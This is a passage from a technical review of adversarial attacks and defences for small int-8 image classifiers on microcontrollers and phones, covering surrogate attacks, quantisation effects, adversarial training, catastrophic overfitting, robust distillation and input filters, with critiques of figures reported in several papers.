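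Two of the reported comparisons for visual wake words overstate the surrogate attack's speed advantage. The text gives Square Attack's time on the slowest board as 67.8 hours, 30.8 times as long as the surrogate attack's, but that is the CIFAR-10 time. The paper's table gives 43.9 hours for visual wake words, or 20 times as long. The 87.8 hours given for the L2 version implies 2,000 queries per image, but the settings Costa and Pinto list for this task have 1,000.

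These times exclude training the surrogate and running PGD on it, which the attacker does on their own computer. Because the surrogate is far larger than the target, an attacker without a small classifier's weights may have to do much more computation than one with them, even though the number of queries is modest.

### Why the two papers disagree about transfer

Costa and Pinto say that adversarial examples transfer poorly from floating-point to integer networks. Huckelberry and colleagues found that their own examples transferred equally well to both, and they present this as contradicting Costa and Pinto. Differences in perturbation size probably explain most of the disagreement.

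With a budget of 8/255, most pixel values can move by up to eight levels. Rounding changes each value by at most half a level, or about 6% of the budget. DeepFool's mean change was 0.27 levels, less than the largest rounding error. The budget in the 2026 experiments was about 40 times the largest one in Costa and Pinto's PGD curves.

The attacks also have different aims. PGD's images can end up well past the boundary, while DeepFool, GeoDA and the Boundary Attack stop close to it. The two attacks that transferred best in Costa and Pinto's experiments, AutoAttack and L-infinity Carlini-Wagner, produced perturbations much larger than the minimum, and the two papers' results agree for these attacks.

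The surrogate may also have hidden some of the effect of quantisation. It differed from both versions of the target in architecture and training, so its adversarial examples already had to cross decision boundaries that didn't match its own. The small shift between a floating-point network and its int-8 version would hardly show next to that mismatch. To settle the matter, an experiment could compute PGD images on the floating-point version at budgets from half a level to eight levels and test them all on the int-8 network.

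### Testing the int-8 version of a model

An evaluator who owns the model has both versions and doesn't need to train a surrogate. These results suggest the following procedure for a model with a chosen budget such as 8/255:

1. Run Auto-PGD, or the whole of AutoAttack, on the floating-point version.
2. Round the altered images to whole pixel levels, check that they are still within the budget, and classify them with the int-8 network.
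3. For the images that survive, run PGD on a simulation of the int-8 network, using the straight-through estimator.
4. Run Square Attack on the simulation's unrounded logits, where small improvements are visible.
5. Count an image as misclassified if any of these attacks fools the real int-8 network.

In the third step, PGD should keep an unrounded copy of the image between iterations. If it rounded to whole levels after each update of 0.4 levels, the image would never change. With an unrounded copy, two updates in the same direction add up to 0.8 levels, which rounds to one level at the network's input.

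Nearly all of this work runs on a workstation. Confirming 10,000 finished images on the device takes one forward pass per image, which adds up to about 40 minutes on the slowest of the three boards. This check matters most at small budgets, where a slight difference in rounding can decide whether an attack succeeds.

Costa and Pinto limit their conclusions to microcontrollers because phone and graphics processors use different quantisation schemes and run different network architectures, so phones need separate tests. A phone's software may also leave some layers in floating point, which would change both the rounding and the scores an attacker sees.

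## Training small classifiers to resist attack

Converting a network to integers gives it little real protection, so a small classifier must get its robustness from training or from preprocessing its input. The best-tested method is adversarial training, which generates adversarial images throughout training and updates the network's weights on them.

### A minimum over weights, a maximum over perturbations

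Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; w) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum is the fixed-budget attacker's problem, and the minimum is ordinary training on the loss the attack produces. For each batch, the program attacks the images with the weights w fixed, then updates w with the perturbations fixed.

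For the linear model with weights (3, −4) and a clean margin of 1, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 lowers the margin to 0.3, and adversarial training computes the loss from this lower margin. If the weights were (3, −1) and the bias gave the same clean margin, the margin under attack would be 0.6. Adversarial training favours the second model even if its weights fit the clean data slightly less well, so it usually lowers clean accuracy.

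FGSM finds the exact maximum loss on a two-class linear model. On a deep network it may find a much lower loss, so training can reduce the loss that FGSM finds without reducing the true maximum.

### The training bill

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per batch. FGSM training adds one of each for the attack, and training with ten-step PGD adds ten of each. The table shows the arithmetic needed to train ResNet-8 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It counts each attack step as equivalent to two forward passes and each weight update as equivalent to three, because the update also needs the weight gradients.

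| Training | Forward passes per batch | Backward passes per batch | Multiply-accumulates per image | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 38 million | 188 trillion |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | 63 million | 314 trillion |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 11 | 289 million | 1,444 trillion |

PGD training takes 11 times as many passes as ordinary training and about 7.7 times the arithmetic. Reusing layers between steps, as Spiking-PGD does, can reduce this computation.

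The gap in training hours is narrower than the gap in passes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 takes about two hours to train with PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours with the strongest single-step methods that need only two passes. Work that every run shares, such as loading images, may be part of the reason the gap in hours is narrower.

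Training the microcontroller-sized ResNet-8 described earlier with PGD takes less than three times the arithmetic of one full AutoAttack test on it, so there is little reason to save computation on networks this small by training against a weaker attack. There is more reason to do so for phone-sized networks. Training MobileNetV2 with ten-step PGD on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs for 100 epochs would take about 600 times as much arithmetic as the ResNet-8 run.

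### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly, with almost no sign in the training loss. Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 of 100.

Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took 75 batches. In a similar run with weights saved every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive saves, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so FGSM, the attack used in training, no longer gave a useful direction.

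A short iterative attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network, so anyone who monitored progress with the shorter attack would have thought training was going well.

The cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. This warning period is too short for once-per-epoch checks to catch reliably. The images with the smallest clean margins tended to lose their robustness first.

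### What causes the collapse

Pan argues that the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss but destroy robustness. Pan tested this with a running average of the weights, which kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robust accuracy. The training loss therefore provided almost no pressure to return to the robust weights.

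The weight average's survival is limited evidence because the average changes slowly. Each update keeps 99.95% of the old average, so 100 batches after a collapse the new weights make up only about 5% of it. Older training logs provide stronger evidence. Of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average also collapsed in four, 6 to 24 epochs later, and never collapsed in the other seven.

Other work examines what the network learns rather than how its weights move. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that some FGSM examples lower the loss they were meant to raise, and that a few of these appear before the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden learned response to a particular trigger pattern. The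 trigger would be the FGSM perturbation itself, much as in label leaking.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The four accounts are compatible, since weights that drift unchecked could also encode a trigger.

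### Remedies and their scores

*SORA* groups the remedies by what they change. Some add randomness to the attack, some penalise suspicious examples or gradients, and others adapt the step size or start from perturbations saved earlier in training. The table gives the robust accuracy Pan reports under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation over several runs. The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

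| Training method | Main idea | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | None | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 14.9 ± 3.8% |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 16.3 ± 0.7% |
| N-FGSM | More noise, no clipping | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 18.8 ± 0.1% |
| GradAlign | Penalty on gradients that change direction nearby | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 17.9 ± 0.2% |
| N-AAER | Penalty on examples that lower the loss | 47.4 ± 0.2% | 8.7 ± 11.7% |
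| FGSM-PGI | Start from earlier perturbations | 49.9 ± 0.1% | 19.6 ± 0.1% |
| Pan's method | Reset to averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 20.5 ± 0.1% |
| PGD | Multi-step attack | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 17.0 ± 0.1% |
| PGD, averaged weights | Multi-step attack | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% |

Plain FGSM still scores 37% because the benchmark keeps the weights that did best under PGD on a validation set, presumably from before the collapse. Scores with the random start vary widely, which suggests that the random start helps in some runs but not others. On Tiny-ImageNet, the spread of scores with the penalty is larger than their mean, so at least one run probably failed, although *Time-Efficient Evaluation* presents the penalty as a way to eliminate the collapse.

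PGD training scores lower than several single-step methods, even though PGD is the stronger attack. Averaging the PGD-trained model's weights adds 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, which matches the best of those methods. Much of the gap between methods may therefore come from the training recipe rather than the attack.

Pan's method trains on clean and adversarial images together and penalises differences between their logits. If validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their running average. A run takes 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training.

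The reset clearly rescued one run, which finished at 50.6%. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the same run reset an epoch too late and finished at 7.9%. The evidence that the reset works in general is weak. Two of four runs collapsed without it, but only one of the four runs with it triggered a reset. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

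### Learning from a robust teacher

In robust distillation, a large network that already resists attack guides a small one. The small network, or student S, learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher T gives the clean one:

loss = (1 − λ) · CE(S(x), y) + λ · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match:

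KL(t ‖ s) = Σ_k t_k · log(t_k / s_k)

The program finds δ by running PGD against the student. Some versions replace the true label in the first term with the teacher's probabilities or divide the logits by a temperature.

Suppose the teacher gives the clean cat photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for ship, while the student gives the perturbed photograph from the first section about 0.42, 0.56 and 0.02. The divergence is 0.21, and it reaches zero once the student matches the teacher. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the probability of cat towards 1. Distillation therefore doesn't train a small network to be more certain than a large one, which may help when the student has little capacity.

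Defensive distillation, despite the similar name, has no robust teacher.

Only the loss uses the teacher, and it needs one teacher forward pass per image. With WideResNet-28-10 as the teacher, that pass takes about 5 billion multiply-accumulates, about 17 times as many as the rest of a ten-step PGD update of ResNet-8. Computing the teacher's probabilities once and storing them avoids most of this work, though random crops and flips change the image and may require new outputs.

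Whether distillation appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. A distilled ResNet-18 that reached 48% under AutoAttack would score almost four points higher than plain PGD training in the table above, but more than two points lower than PGD with averaged weights. Extra data can matter even more, since the PreActResNet-18 trained on generated images reached 58.5%. A fair test would give the student and the directly trained network the same data, weight averaging and number of epochs. The same applies to MobileNetV2, whose score also depends on whether its input images are 32×32 or enlarged.

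### Six defences on microcontroller networks

Costa and Pinto tested defences on the three small classifiers that they had attacked. Four of the defences change the training:

- Defensive distillation.
- Adversarial training with PGD.
- Ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples computed on other networks.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training, which also uses PGD but penalises the distance between the network's representations of clean and attacked images.

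The other two defences clean the input. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, while PixelDefend uses a generative network.

For the training defences, Costa and Pinto retrained the floating-point network and then converted it to integers. The table gives the clean accuracy of the int-8 versions.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Visual wake words | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|
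| None | 87.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 74.8% | 97.4% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3% | 77.9% | 95.1% |
| Feature Squeezing | 83.0% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| PixelDefend | 84.9% | – | – |

PGD training lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 points on visual wake words. Both networks then fall below the accuracy that MLPerf Tiny requires, 85% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for visual wake words. Feature Squeezing appears to raise accuracy on visual wake words by 5.6 points, which is hard to believe because the filter removes detail. The accuracies with and without the filter may have been measured on different test images.

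Conversion to int-8 lowered the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by only 0.4 points. The next table shows each defence's int-8 accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images computed on its floating-point version. For the two attacks that have no perturbation budget, it also gives the mean L2 length of the perturbations.

| Defence | AutoAttack, accuracy | Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity), accuracy | Carlini-Wagner, L2 length | DeepFool, L2 length |
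|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Defensive distillation | 65.7% | 5.0% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| PGD adversarial training | 73.2% | 18.0% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.25 | 0.08 |

PGD training made the network more robust. DeepFool needed perturbations about five times as long, and Carlini-Wagner two and a half times as long. Sinkhorn training increased these distances slightly more. The PGD-trained network also remained robust after quantisation, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.3% in floating point and 73.2% at int-8. But AutoAttack's budget was only about one pixel level, so the int-8 result is weak evidence of robustness at the usual budget of eight.

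Defensive distillation's 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack probably reflects a failure of the attack. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner needed almost the same perturbations as on the undefended network, so the nearest misclassified inputs were about as close as before. AutoAttack's DLR loss normally works against distillation, but not if the code passes it saturated probabilities instead of logits. This may have happened when Costa and Pinto adapted the attack to another software framework. The Boundary Attack also failed. Run directly on the int-8 version, it left 80.0% accuracy, while GeoDA, which also uses only predicted labels, left 3.0%.

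Ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made by attacking other networks, gave no protection on CIFAR-10. Costa and Pinto suggest that stronger attacks on those networks would have made the examples more useful for training.

They count a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stays within 20 points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. They conclude that every defence that meets this standard in floating point also meets it on the integer versions. Some defences meet it only at int-8. For example, distillation against L2 Square Attack gave 50.0% accuracy in floating point and 80.0% at int-8. Score-based attacks often stop making progress when outputs are rounded, so the higher int-8 accuracy is weak evidence of extra robustness.

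### Cleaning the input on a microcontroller

Feature Squeezing looks almost as good as PGD training on CIFAR-10. With it, the int-8 network kept 70.6% accuracy on AutoAttack's images and 71.4% on Carlini-Wagner's, compared with 55.2% and 58.6% with PixelDefend. On coffee plants, where the perturbations were larger, Feature Squeezing kept only 14.4% and 15.2%.

However, Costa and Pinto computed all these adversarial images on the undefended networks and never attacked the network and the cleaning step together. They explain that such defences mask gradients and give a false sense of security, which is a good reason to run an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated PixelDefend with BPDA, which also suits the rounding in Feature Squeezing. The 70.6% therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

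The training defences fit on any microcontroller that can run the original network, because they change only the values of its weights. Feature Squeezing needs little memory, but Costa and Pinto recommend it only for chips with a signal-processing or floating-point unit, mainly because of its smoothing filter. PixelDefend doesn't fit, because its generative network has more than two million parameters, about 25 times as many as the ResNet-8 it protects. Costa and Pinto suggest combining PGD or Sinkhorn training with Feature Squeezing, but didn't test the combination.

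### Six filters on phone-sized networks

Mukta and colleagues make the stronger claim that filters fail on networks built from depthwise-separable convolutions. They passed FGSM images for ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 through six filters. At the smallest budget, 0.001 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the attack's success rate on ResNet50 was 94.2%, similar to the suspiciously high 90.8% on MobileNetV2 and 100% on EfficientNetB0.

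All three networks had classified every image correctly beforehand, so scaling errors are the likelier explanation. The paper reports each perturbation's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared change to the pixels grows. The PSNR for EfficientNetB0 is 4.56 decibels at every budget. This corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 151 levels out of 255, roughly the difference between a photograph and a blank white image.

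Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling. They exclude EfficientNetB0 from their comparison of image quality but keep its attack results. They used Keras, whose EfficientNetB0 takes pixel values from 0 to 255. If the attack code clipped those values to the range from −1 to 1, it would have erased the picture. That would explain why the attack nearly always succeeded and why no filter could undo it.

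The other two networks have a subtler problem. At a budget of 0.001, MobileNetV2's pixels should change by 0.13 levels, but the reported PSNR of 51.16 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 0.71. Dropping the fractions when storing the images would produce this larger change. A value of 120 lowered by 0.13 becomes 119, while one raised by 0.13 stays at 120, so about half the values fall by a full level.

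The same assumption reproduces the PSNR at the larger budgets if ResNet50's pixels ranged from 0 to 1. In that case, ResNet50 received twice as large a perturbation as MobileNetV2 at the same nominal budget. The 90.8% is more plausible for changes of up to one level than for changes of up to an eighth of a level, but it isn't a result for the stated budget.

The next table gives the share of successful attacks that each filter reversed at the smallest budget. The paper defines this rate over all images, but its figures match only a rate over successful attacks. For example, the 52.23% for ResNet50 is 246 of 471 successful attacks.

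| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Median filter | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Shrink and enlarge | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

Mukta and colleagues attribute the differences to depthwise-separable convolutions. Without EfficientNetB0, that conclusion rests on one network of each kind, and the two also differ in size and training. The gap between them is large for 4-bit colour but only four points for JPEG, where the confidence intervals overlap. In these tests, none of the filters reliably restored the right answer, even against a single-step attack computed without the filter.

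The paper also proposes using the filters to detect attacks, by classifying each image with and without filtering and rejecting it if the outputs differ too much. But its own results suggest that this detector would mostly reject clean images. On EfficientNetB0, filtering reduced accuracy on clean images by about 23 points on average, while the paper describes the outputs for attacked images as largely unchanged.

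Reversing the rule wouldn't help, because filtering also leaves most clean predictions unchanged. The paper reports an added time of under a millisecond per image, but this covers only the filter. Classifying the image a second time would add about 390 milliseconds for MobileNetV2 on the processor used in the tests.
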